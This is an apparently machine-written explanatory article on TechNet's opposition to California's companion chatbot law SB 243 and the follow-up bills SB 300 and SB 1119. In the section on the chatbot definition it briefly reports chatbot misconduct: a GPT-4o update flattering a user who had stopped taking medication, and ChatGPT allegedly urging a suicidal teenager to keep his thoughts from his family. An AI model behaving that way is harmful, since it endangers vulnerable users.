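# TechNet's position on California's companion chatbot law, SB 243

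## TechNet and the two California chatbot bills of 2025

TechNet is an American trade association for technology companies. In 2025 it lobbied against two California bills on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. The state legislature passed both bills. On October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the milder one, SB 243 by State Senator Steve Padilla, and vetoed the stricter one, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

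TechNet opposed SB 243 throughout. It is listed as an opponent for the bill's first committee hearing in April and for the final vote in September, and no known public record shows that it withdrew its opposition. The day after the signing, Lima-Strong (2025), in the Tech Policy Press article *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, still counted TechNet among the groups opposing both SB 243 and AB 1064, although some other technology associations had by then come to accept SB 243. TechNet fought AB 1064 harder. It bought advertisements against that bill, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in September in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, and it publicly thanked Newsom after he vetoed it.

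### The association and its members

TechNet's *Our Story* describes the association as a network of technology chief executives and senior executives. It lobbies in Washington and all 50 states from ten offices, including one in Sacramento, California's capital. In *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), a letter to the legislature about a later chatbot bill, TechNet said it had 100 member businesses with a total of five million employees.

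Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for California and the Southwest, speaks for the group in California. He also covers Arizona, Hawaii and Nevada, according to TechNet's *Robert Boykin*. Before joining TechNet, he worked for more than ten years in the State Assembly, the legislature's lower house, including as chief of staff to Assemblymember Jose Medina, and then lobbied for the state's health plans. He testified in person on SB 243 at a July 2025 hearing, which the legal newspaper Daily Journal covered in *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). He also made TechNet's press statements on the two bills that autumn.

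Lima-Strong names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as TechNet members. TechNet's own announcements, both undated, confirm this for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for Meta.

TechNet's members range from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to a dog-walking company, so they are unlikely to have shared one view of chatbot regulation, and many may have had none. TechNet wrote its July 2025 letter against SB 243 "on behalf of TechNet and our members", but the text that legislative staff reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) names no member. TechNet's position therefore does not show whether OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic pushed for the letter or disliked it.

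### Why the bills arose

Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, after the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida whose mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the companion chatbot he had used. In August 2025, when the bill was already in the Assembly, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in Southern California, sued OpenAI over his death.

Garcia campaigned for the bill and testified at several hearings, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. After learning of the Raine case, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature to press the need for safeguards. The Raine case was also relevant to TechNet's central objection to SB 243, which was that the bill covered general-purpose models. These models are built for many tasks and not marketed as companions. Raine had used one of them, ChatGPT.

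### What each bill set out to do

SB 243 places duties on operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users to crisis services. These duties apply to users of all ages. Operators have further duties to users they know are minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break.

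AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, dealt only with people under 18. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. So a company could comply with SB 243 by adding notices and procedures to an existing product, but AB 1064 might have required it to keep children off that product.

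Padilla and Bauer-Kahan backed each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. Bauer-Kahan also chaired the Assembly committee that heard SB 243 in July, so TechNet was arguing against that bill before the legislator who wrote AB 1064. Lobbying groups, by contrast, treated the bills as alternatives. Lima-Strong reported in September that several industry associations that had opposed both bills came to favor SB 243 over AB 1064, while children's safety groups withdrew their support from SB 243 as amendments weakened it.

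Padilla's office slightly overstated the case when it called SB 243 the first law of its kind in the nation, since New York had enacted a similar requirement for crisis protocols and AI disclosure in May 2025.

### SB 243's path through the legislature

A California bill can change substantially between its introduction and its final vote, so "TechNet opposed SB 243" covers opposition to several different texts. According to *The Legislative Process*, a citizens' guide from the California State Senate, a bill goes first to one or more policy committees in the house where it began. At each hearing, the author presents the bill, supporters and opponents testify, and the committee votes to pass, amend or defeat it. Between hearings, the author can also submit "author's amendments", which need the committee chair's signature but no separate hearing. An author who has been negotiating with opponents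 can therefore bring a new text to the next committee.

After the full house passes the bill, it goes through the same steps in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the bill returns to the first for a concurrence vote on whether to accept the changes. The bill then goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature.

SB 243 went through this process in a little over eight months. *CA SB243* (2025), the bill's history on the tracking site LegiScan, shows that lawmakers amended it five times, twice in March and once each in April, July and September. Matching those dates to the votes shows which version each group of lawmakers voted on.

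| Date (2025) | Vote | Ayes–noes | Text before the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 12–0 | March 28 |
| April 30 | Senate Health Committee | 8–0 | April 21 |
| May 23 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 | April 21 |
| June 3 | Full Senate | 28–5 | April 21 |
| July 8 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11–1 | July 3 |
| July 15 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | July 3 |
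| August 29 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 13–1 | July 3 |
| September 10 | Full Assembly | 59–1 | September 4 |
| September 11 | Senate concurrence | 33–3 | September 4 |

Newsom signed the bill on October 13, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 243 never drew more than five noes in a recorded vote, so TechNet and its allies had little prospect of defeating it on the floor. Their realistic options were to seek changes to the text and, if it passed, a veto from the governor.

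The bill's text changed most in the September 4 amendments, which were made on the Assembly floor after the final committee hearing, so no committee held a hearing on the version that became law. The Assembly voted on that version six days later, and the Senate voted the day after that. Two people told Lima-Strong, on condition of anonymity, that the drafters had consulted Newsom's office on these changes. If so, anyone who asked Newsom to veto SB 243 that month was asking him to reject language his staff had helped shape.

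### Bill analyses and registered opposition

Most of what the public can learn about TechNet's position comes from bill analyses, which are reports that legislative staff write before a hearing or floor vote. Staff describe current law and what the bill would change, often quote arguments from each side, and usually list supporters and opponents at the end. The organizations listed as opponents are called the registered opposition.

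An organization gets onto the list by sending a position letter. According to *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, a page by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, letters must arrive by noon one week before the hearing for staff to include them. For the July 8 hearing, staff quoted TechNet's letter at length, answered it nearly point by point, and rejected most of it. A week later, in an analysis that the California Legislature published for the Assembly Judiciary Committee, staff described the opponents as "an industry coalition, led by TechNet".

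Committees differ in how they keep such lists current, and the clearest published rules come from committees that did not handle SB 243. The Senate Human Services Committee requires a new letter after any substantial amendment. It also leaves out letters marked "oppose unless amended", so only outright opposition counts. For floor votes, its staff list only the positions they can verify. In the California State Assembly's *Position Letters*, one Assembly committee makes organizations responsible for sending an updated letter if their position changes. In the Assembly's *Hearing Dates & Deadlines*, another warns that its floor analysis may omit support and opposition altogether if nobody has sent updated letters.

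The support and opposition lists for SB 243 suggest that staff did some checking, though perhaps not enough to catch everything. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), written for the April hearing, lists Common Sense Media (a children's advocacy group) and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics among the supporters. Both withdrew their support in the days before the final votes, and neither is on the support list in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), which carries the note "Verified 9/10/25". Both documents list TechNet as an opponent.

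But the September list also names the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) as an opponent, and less than two weeks later Lima-Strong reported that CCIA's state policy manager found SB 243 the more reasonable of the two bills. CCIA may have softened its position only after September 10, or it may never have sent a new letter. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition that asked Newsom to veto both bills, is not on the list. Being listed is good evidence that an organization opposed the bill at some stage, but weaker evidence of its position on the day of the vote.

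The quoted arguments can be even older. In the same September analysis, staff quoted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objecting to a ban on chatbots giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals. The quotation is identical to the one in the April analysis, but by September staff no longer listed that ban among the bill's duties.

The letters would clear up much of this, but they are hard to get. They are public records, and the legislature usually provides them on request but does not post them online. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, reported that it had spent a year seeking access to the portal where lobbyists file the letters, and that the legislature had refused. Without the letters, outsiders have to rely on the analyses and on brief testimony at hearings. Jerry Hill, a former Democratic state senator, complained to CalMatters that some committee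 staff slant what they write. In February 2026 two Assembly members, one of them Bauer-Kahan, introduced bills to put the letters online.

The analyses also don't cover the bill's final month. Staff finished the last one on SB 243 on the morning of September 11, before the Senate's concurrence vote, and Newsom signed the bill on October 13. The analyses therefore don't summarize anything TechNet sent the governor's office in between.

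## TechNet's objections to SB 243 and what the amendments changed

TechNet set out its objections in a letter to lawmakers that Robert Boykin wrote for a coalition of trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA. PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues* dates the letter to July 1, 2025. A week later, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered every objection except the one about lawsuits. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff addressed that one the following week.

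Most of the letter depends on the premise that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "simply don't present the same risk of deception or harm" as a chatbot built to play a character. If so, SB 243 would cost the operators of these models money and protect few people. Committee staff and Padilla rejected this premise. The September 4 amendments then cut several of the duties TechNet had complained about, but the bill could still apply to general-purpose models.

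### The definition of a companion chatbot

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of how its maker markets it. The definition covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The July version of the bill exempted only customer service bots.

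Padilla's original January text covered only user-created characters that seemed to have "a unique personality and perspectives", according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). That describes Character.AI, the platform Sewell Setzer had used, much better than it describes ChatGPT. Padilla's March amendments introduced the broader wording.

TechNet called this definition "overbroad," arguing that people who use general-purpose models are much less likely to be confused about whether they are talking to a bot. Committee staff replied that the bill's main purpose was to protect people who form intense relationships with chatbots, which can happen even when they know they are talking to software. Staff cited a New York Times profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. They also noted that OpenAI had partly withdrawn an update to GPT-4o four days after release because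 the model had become too flattering. One user reported that it had praised them after they said they had stopped taking their medication.

Staff had less evidence on how common such relationships are. They cited a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which a small group used it for companionship and reported more loneliness and less contact with other people. TechNet could fairly have cited the same survey in support of its position. But a small share of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people. OpenAI counted more than nine million weekly users in California that summer, so a hypothetical 1% would be more than 90,000.

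Boykin repeated the argument in person before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 15. "We completely agree with the intent of the bill", he told members, according to the Daily Journal, but he warned that its definitions would cover Gemini and perhaps education software. TechNet therefore wanted lawmakers to regulate character chatbots but exclude general-purpose models. Asked about the opposition a week earlier, Padilla had spoken of an effort to "choke off any kind of regulation around AI", as StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots* (2025) reported. That description doesn't fit TechNet's letter very well, since TechNet had asked for a narrower definition and a different enforcer.

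Padilla gave a fuller answer in his August 27 letter to fellow legislators, which the California State Senate (2025) published. He wrote that Adam Raine had started using ChatGPT for homework and that the conversations then grew more personal. According to the court filings Padilla cited, Raine repeatedly told the chatbot that he was going to kill himself, and it encouraged him to keep those thoughts from his family. OpenAI's representatives said that safeguards such as crisis referrals work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Padilla concluded that it was "not only appropriate but also necessary" for SB 243 to keep covering general-purpose models.

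If the family's account is right, a general-purpose model caused the kind of harm that TechNet associated with character chatbots. One case can't show how often this happens, but it makes a blanket exemption for general-purpose models hard to defend.

Eight days after Padilla's letter, the September 4 amendments left the core definition unchanged, word for word. They did widen the exemptions, which in LegiScan's copy of the enacted law cover:

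- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game bots that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions.

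The first exemption probably covers a research tool that a company provides to its employees. The word "only" probably excludes ChatGPT as the public uses it, because some people also use it for companionship. TechNet had called the definition its "primary issue" with the bill, but it won few of the changes it wanted there.

TechNet also complained that operators could not tell which products the definition covered. It asked whether a model that conducts a mock interview would be meeting a user's social needs, and whether a model that can draw on earlier queries would "sustain a relationship". Staff conceded that the terms "may appear ambiguous" but traced "social needs" to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who used the idea to describe the human need to belong, usually met through friends, partners and family. They wrote that a mock interview would not normally count, and that recalling past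 conversations is how relationships develop.

The answer about Maslow is sensible, but it appears only in the staff analysis, and the bill never defined the phrase. The answer about memory nearly concedes TechNet's point, since any assistant that remembers past chats would seem to meet that part of the definition. The September amendments clarified neither phrase, and they used "sustain a relationship" again to limit the exemption for smart speakers.

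### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

The July text required operators to tell every user that the chatbot was not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. TechNet considered this unnecessary for general-purpose models. It had held this view since at least April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the coalition making the same objection in the same words. TechNet added that a 2018 California law, SB 1001, already required bots to disclose their identity.

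That overstated what SB 1001 does. The 2018 law forbids using a bot to deceive someone about its identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It does not cover a chatbot that poses as a friend and sells nothing. Assembly Judiciary Committee staff noted that SB 1001 applies only where there is intent to mislead, while SB 243 required notice regardless of intent. The privacy committee's staff repeated that deception was not the bill's main concern.

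Under the September text, operators must tell users in general that the chatbot is an AI only if it would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, and the law sets no schedule for that notice. Operators must tell users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI, whether or not the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person. The three-hour reminder remains only for these minors, and it must also suggest a break.

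An adult who uses ChatGPT is unlikely to mistake it for a person, so its operator probably doesn't have to notify that adult that it isn't one. This is close to what TechNet wanted. The new rule also depends on whether users are confused, the test that TechNet had based its argument on and staff had dismissed.

### Annual reports and third-party audits

The July version of SB 243 required operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they had detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot itself had raised the subject. It also required regular third-party audits. TechNet argued that both requirements would add significant costs for general-purpose models "without a significant risk reduction or benefit to users".

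Staff replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detect talk of self-harm and direct users to crisis services. Staff assumed from this that the companies probably already count such cases. They acknowledged that audits might cost money but said they would stop companies from "grading their own homework". Neither side estimated the cost.

Padilla at first moved away from TechNet's position on audits. His July 3 amendments, which followed TechNet's letter dated July 1, required the auditor to be independent and the operator to publish a summary of the results. The September amendments then removed the audits. John Bennett, the committee consultant who had prepared the July 8 analysis, described this change in his Assembly floor analysis, *SB 243* (2025), as replacing audits with self-reporting. But the bill had included annual reports since January. Operators must now describe their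 safety protocols in those reports, and no outside body is responsible for checking them.

The amendments removed a requirement that operators report how often their chatbot brought up suicide, which was the number most likely to expose a faulty product. Beginning on July 1, 2027, operators must still report how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have for suicidal content. The amendments also added a requirement that operators use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.

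The reports may have been changed mainly because of free speech concerns, not cost. In July, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff warned that forcing companies to count particular kinds of speech might violate the First Amendment, citing *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 federal appeals court decision against a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate controversial content. Staff noted that Padilla was already interested in rewriting the reporting section for this reason, and he told the committee he would keep working on the free speech problems.

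### Minors and age verification

TechNet objected that "requiring disclosures to minor users" would force platforms to find out for certain which users were minors, and that age verification is costly and invades privacy. Staff answered that the bill did not require this. It required a notice to all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

Staff were right about the July text. TechNet's objection fits the January version, which required operators to warn minor users and their parents, but Padilla removed that language on March 28. TechNet seems to have been arguing against a version three months out of date. When Bennett reprinted this part of the letter in an earlier floor analysis, *SB 243* (2025), he left out the sentences about minors and age verification.

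The September amendments created duties toward minors. Besides giving the notices, operators must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a minor or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. But these duties apply only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, so they don't require a company to check anyone's age. The drawback is that a company that learns less about its users has fewer duties. If the law had been in force when Raine was using ChatGPT, the extra protections would have depended on whether OpenAI knew he was 16.

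### The right to sue

SB 243 gives a private right of action to anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation. A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees, and can ask for a court order. The $1,000 is a minimum, although StateScoop described the damages as "up to $1,000".

TechNet called the bill's private right of action "overly punitive" because it would expose operators to liability for trivial failures, such as a glitch that blocked a three-hour reminder. It wanted the state attorney general to be the only enforcer. TechNet argued that companies could then ask one regulator for guidance and learn from published judgments, whereas private lawsuits are open to abuse and tend to end in confidential settlements.

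The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff answered that a missed notice alone would not support a lawsuit, because "injury in fact" is an established legal test that requires concrete harm, actual or imminent. Their example was a user who had a mental health episode after a chatbot failed to provide a crisis referral. Staff expected that anyone who could prove such harm would probably seek actual damages well above $1,000.

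This test can greatly change what an operator owes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a software fault stops one required notice from reaching 10,000 users. If each could collect $1,000, the operator would owe $10 million. If only 20 could show that the missing notice harmed them, the operator would owe at least $20,000 plus their attorney's fees. If nobody could, it would owe no damages. Since September, a missed three-hour reminder counts as a violation only if the user is a known minor.

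The staff's reply answers the $10 million scenario well, though a committee analysis does not bind a judge. The reply is weaker on TechNet's point about settlements, because a company may settle a weak case when fighting it would cost more. Padilla acknowledged on July 15 that the state's courts were "on the verge of collapse" but insisted on a remedy specific to this harm. The September amendments did not change the right to sue.

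### What the September 4 amendments did overall

The table compares TechNet's objections with the law as enacted in 2025. A later bill, SB 300, would change the section on notices and crisis protocols. It was before an Assembly committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan.

| TechNet's objection | July 3 text | Enacted text | Did TechNet get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition covers general-purpose models | Exempts only customer service bots | Same core definition, with more exemptions | Mostly no |
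| "Social needs" and "sustain a relationship" are vague | Undefined | Undefined | No |
| Reminders are unnecessary | For all users, at the start and every three hours | For users in general, only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person; every three hours for known minors | Mostly yes |
| Reports cost too much | Yearly counts of suicidal thoughts detected and of chatbots raising suicide | Yearly referral counts and protocols, from July 2027 | Partly |
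| Audits cost too much | Regular independent audits with a public summary | None | Yes |
| Duties to minors would force age checks | No separate duties to minors | Duties only to known minors | No age checks required in either text |
| Private right of action is too punitive | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Same | No |

The amendments also removed a duty that TechNet did not object to in the parts of its letter that staff quoted. Until September, the bill required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Staff thought this would cover unprompted messages such as "I miss you". Eight days before the duty was removed, Padilla's August 27 letter still listed the prevention of "addictive engagement patterns" first among the bill's safeguards.

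The Electronic Frontier Foundation had attacked the ban as an unconstitutional restriction on speech. It had also attacked the suicide protocol and the notice about suitability for minors, but both are in the enacted law. The amendments arguably broadened the protocol. Operators previously needed a plan for responding to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, and they now also need one for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content.

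Several of the bill's supporters thought the amended version was too weak. On September 7, Haworth (2025), the executive director of Tech Oversight California, wrote to Padilla to withdraw the group's support. She gave four reasons: weaker protections, including duties that depend on operators knowing a user's age; exemptions for products such as video games and smart speakers; the loss of audits; and the delay in reporting until 2027. Her complaint about video games is the weakest, since the exemption doesn't cover game chatbots that can discuss mental health or self-harm.

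The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics warned lawmakers that the bill could now "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not". Lima-Strong, who obtained the group's letter, reported that it wanted key protections restored, including the audits. Common Sense Media withdrew its support for the bill. Lima-Strong did not quote the organization's reasons, but its chief executive, Jim Steyer, called what had happened to SB 243 "very disappointing" and urged Newsom to sign AB 1064 instead.

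Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, blamed "dirty tricks" by tech groups for diluting the bill. Lima-Strong reported that tech groups had secured significant concessions and that they praised Padilla for working with them on the language, which is some evidence of industry influence. But he did not trace any particular change to TechNet, which still had concerns about the bill after the amendments. CCIA and other groups were lobbying on the same text, so TechNet can't be credited with the removal of the audits, for example, just because its letter had asked for something similar.

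The governor's office may have had more influence on the amendments. It declined to comment on either bill, but two anonymous sources told Lima-Strong that the drafters had consulted it on the amendments. Padilla said he had been working "very collaboratively" with the office. He said he would have liked the strongest possible protections but needed a bill that the legislature would pass and the governor would sign.

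## Whether TechNet dropped its opposition to SB 243

TechNet probably still opposed SB 243 when Newsom signed it, and no known public record shows otherwise. But few sources cover its position in the five and a half weeks between the September 4 amendments and the signing, and two of the most obvious ones are weaker evidence than they look. Its position became harder to describe in 2026, when it argued against Padilla's attempts to go further partly by asking lawmakers to give the existing law a chance.

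### The evidence from September and October 2025

The September 4 amendments removed the audits and most of the reminders TechNet had complained about, which gave it a reason to reconsider. But staff at the Office of Senate Floor Analyses still named TechNet as one of five opponents in the list marked "Verified 9/10/25". They had dropped supporters who withdrew, so they would probably have removed TechNet too if it had told them it no longer opposed the bill. Its name would have stayed if it had softened its position without telling them.

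That may have happened with CCIA, which is also on the list. On September 12, two days after staff verified the list, CCIA's state policy director, Megan Stokes, confirmed that her group would ask Newsom to veto AB 1064. Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025), which reported this, mentions no CCIA plan to seek a veto of SB 243.

The Assembly's floor analysis from the same week, Bennett's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), quotes TechNet's coalition as arguing that "despite recent amendments" the definition of a companion chatbot is "still overbroad". This wording comes from the July letter, which staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had quoted two months earlier, so the "recent amendments" must be older than the September ones. The Daily Journal nevertheless printed the sentence just after describing the September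 amendments, as if TechNet were responding to them. The excerpt also still includes a complaint about glitches that block a three-hour notice, with no mention that the bill by then required that notice only for known minors.

Bennett reprinted only part of the letter. He kept the objections to the definition and the right to sue, which the amendments had addressed least, and left out the complaints about reminders, reports and audits. He may have cut what was out of date. TechNet may also have told him which points it still cared about, but nothing in the analysis indicates that it did.

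The best evidence is a statement that Boykin gave Lima-Strong for an article published on September 23. He said that SB 243 "establishes clearer rules" than AB 1064 but that TechNet continued to have "concerns with its approach". Boykin spoke for TechNet after the legislature had passed the final text, so his statement can't date from July.

Boykin may have deliberately chosen "concerns", a softer word than "oppose". Lima-Strong nonetheless presented the statement as an example of a group continuing "to openly oppose both" bills. That reading is reasonable, since lobbyists often use "concerns" for the contents of an opposition letter. In 2026, for example, Assembly staff listed TechNet among the opponents of another chatbot bill and described it as writing about its "concerns" with that bill.

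On October 14, the day after the signing, Lima-Strong wrote that TechNet had continued to oppose both measures. This is the latest direct report of TechNet's position on SB 243 as a bill. But he may have been relying on what Boykin had told him in September, because the article's only quotation from TechNet is about the veto of AB 1064.

TechNet published a statement praising Newsom's veto of AB 1064 and said it looked forward to working with him on "a more balanced approach". No TechNet statement on the signing of SB 243 is known. If TechNet had come to support the bill, it could easily have congratulated Newsom on both decisions. Its silence fits continued opposition somewhat better than support, though TechNet may also have stopped caring much about SB 243 once AB 1064 was vetoed.

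### Whether TechNet asked for a veto

The claim that TechNet asked Newsom to veto SB 243 rests on one secondhand remark. Stokes told the Daily Journal that she believed TechNet planned to send a veto request. The newspaper emailed a TechNet representative, who did not respond.

Stokes was in a reasonable position to know, since CCIA had joined TechNet's July letter. However, she was describing another organization's plan rather than a letter she had seen, and no such letter has been found. The article's headline and opening say that tech groups were asking Newsom to veto both bills, but it confirms only CCIA's request for a veto of AB 1064.

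Not finding the letter proves little, because the legislature's staff had finished their last analysis by then and groups don't have to publish what they send the governor. Some requests did become public, however. CCIA posted the AB 1064 request that it and its co-signers sent on September 19 (CCIA, 2025). Lima-Strong obtained letters from the American Innovators Network and quoted them in the same article as Boykin's statement, but he reported no veto request from TechNet. TechNet could still have sent one later, because Newsom took almost three more weeks to decide. The evidence shows that a CCIA official expected TechNet to request a veto, but it doesn't establish that TechNet did so.

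### Where other industry groups stood

By late September, some trade groups that had fought both bills preferred SB 243. Aodhan Downey, a state policy manager at CCIA, told Lima-Strong that SB 243 had ended up with "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064. Adam Kovacevich runs the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon. In an op-ed that circulated in the legislature before the final votes, he called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable".

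A group could prefer SB 243 to AB 1064 without wanting Newsom to sign it. Kovacevich's praise comes close to an endorsement, while Downey only compared the two bills. CCIA's later actions suggest that it found SB 243 at least tolerable. In an October statement, as Newsom worked through his final bills, CCIA (2025) urged him to veto two bills, AB 1064 and SB 771. NetChoice, another tech trade group, wrote to Newsom on September 29 asking him to veto five bills. Daily Journal's *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills* (2025) lists the five, which include AB 1064 but not SB 243.

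The American Innovators Network, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, instead asked Newsom to veto both bills. It warned that SB 243 "opens the door to speculative lawsuits" that small companies would struggle to handle.

TechNet had made a similar complaint about lawsuits in July, and Lima-Strong grouped TechNet with the American Innovators Network. But Boykin's statement that SB 243 had "clearer rules" is milder than anything quoted from that network's letters. TechNet seems to have disliked SB 243 but not made defeating it a priority.

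### SB 300 and the duty to "prevent"

On January 5, 2026, four days after SB 243 took effect, Padilla rewrote SB 300, a bill about conflicts of interest at nonprofits, to tighten SB 243 instead. On January 9, TechNet sent the Senate Judiciary Committee a letter opposing SB 300, which the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA also signed. TechNet called SB 243 "a consequential step" and urged the committee to let the law take effect before changing it.

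The dispute was mostly about one sentence in SB 243, which requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to "institute reasonable measures to prevent" its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. SB 300 would have deleted "institute reasonable measures to", requiring operators to prevent such output. It would also have deleted the word "visual", so that the rule also covered text, and added a ban on "facilitating the exchange" of explicit material.

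TechNet argued that the first change, combined with the existing right to sue, would create "a de facto strict liability regime", in which a company can be liable for harm however careful it was. SB 300 would have changed SB 243's test from what the operator did to stop explicit material to whether any got through. The difference matters because chatbots generate text partly by chance, so an operator can make a bad reply very unlikely but can't easily rule it out.

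Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator's safeguards fail once in a million attempts and that known minors try to get explicit material two million times. About two attempts would succeed. SB 243 would let the operator defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable, but SB 300 would make each explicit reply a violation. SB 300 would therefore treat an operator with excellent safeguards the same as one with none, which TechNet objected to.

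The argument is sound but incomplete. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that SB 300 would make operators liable "regardless of the measures they take". But TechNet's letter omits SB 243's injury requirement, under which an explicit reply that harmed nobody would break the rule without entitling anyone to damages. The staff also drew a different conclusion from TechNet's warning, writing that if companies really faced significant liability under this rule, that raised "significant questions about the safety of these products for minors".

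In arguing for SB 300, Padilla called SB 243 "a critical first step" and said the new bill would strengthen protections for minors against sexually explicit material as the technology changed. He did not explain why reasonable measures were inadequate. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported SB 300, said more directly that operators should "actually prevent" minors from being exposed to such material.

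The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff cited as examples a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, the release of sexually explicit companions by Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. These cases best support the deletion of "visual". SB 243 appears to let a chatbot write explicit text for a known minor as long as it doesn't directly tell the minor to do anything sexual. TechNet told the committee that there were "no clear gaps" for SB 300 to fill, but this gap is visible in the wording of the law, even without waiting for enforcement. TechNet's argument was stronger on "reasonable measures", because eight days after the law took effect nobody could know whether that standard was working.

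The official summary of SB 300 and the bill's text differ on its other change, which concerns when an operator's duties to minors would apply. According to the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, they would apply when an operator had "constructive knowledge" of a user's age, meaning that it should have known. The bill's text uses "actual knowledge", which is hardly different from SB 243. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported SB 300 partly because of the broader standard, which the bill didn't contain.

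The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to 0. TechNet was still listed as an opponent in July, when Assembly staff reprinted much of its January letter. An Assembly committee approved the bill 13–0 in August. According to GovBuddy, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file on August 30, the day before the legislative session ended. The full Assembly never voted on it.

TechNet's opposition may have had little to do with that. The final version of another Padilla bill, SB 1119, deleted the paragraph that SB 300 would have amended, so there was not much point in passing both.

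### SB 1119 and the return of audits

SB 1119 went much further than SB 300. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. Operators that let children use a companion chatbot will have to limit each child by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, among other protections. The law also requires independent child safety audits. The law firm WilmerHale's summary of the session, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), notes that children who suffer actual harm can sue, and their parents can sue on their behalf.

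TechNet did not sign the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an industry letter dated April 14. The signatories were the Chamber, CCIA, the Civil Justice Association of California, the Insights Association and the Software Information Industry Association. They called SB 1119 "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless Padilla amended it. Like TechNet in January, they asked lawmakers to learn from SB 243 first. They also wrongly gave SB 243's effective date as July 1, 2027, which is when its annual reports begin. TechNet's January letter, which the Chamber and CCIA also signed, had the correct date.

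TechNet was absent from the April letter, but by July 1 it had written separately about SB 1119, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists its position as "oppose unless amended". TechNet again argued that there was no record yet of how SB 243 was working. It also complained more specifically that the two laws would overlap. For instance, SB 243 required a reminder to known minors every three hours, while SB 1119 required one "periodically", and TechNet wanted to know whether meeting one rule would satisfy the other.

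TechNet also objected to the return of audits. It wrote that the legislature had removed them from SB 243 "following industry engagement" about their cost and the risk of exposing confidential information. This is the closest TechNet has come to taking credit for a change to SB 243, though it credited the industry rather than itself.

The final text gave TechNet part of what it had asked for. According to the chaptered version in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the new law deletes SB 243's separate duties to known minors, which removes the conflict over reminders. It also keeps the standard that TechNet had defended against SB 300, requiring operators to take "reasonable measures to prevent" a list of harmful outputs, including obscene material. But the bill kept its audit requirement, and its new right to sue is in addition to SB 243's.

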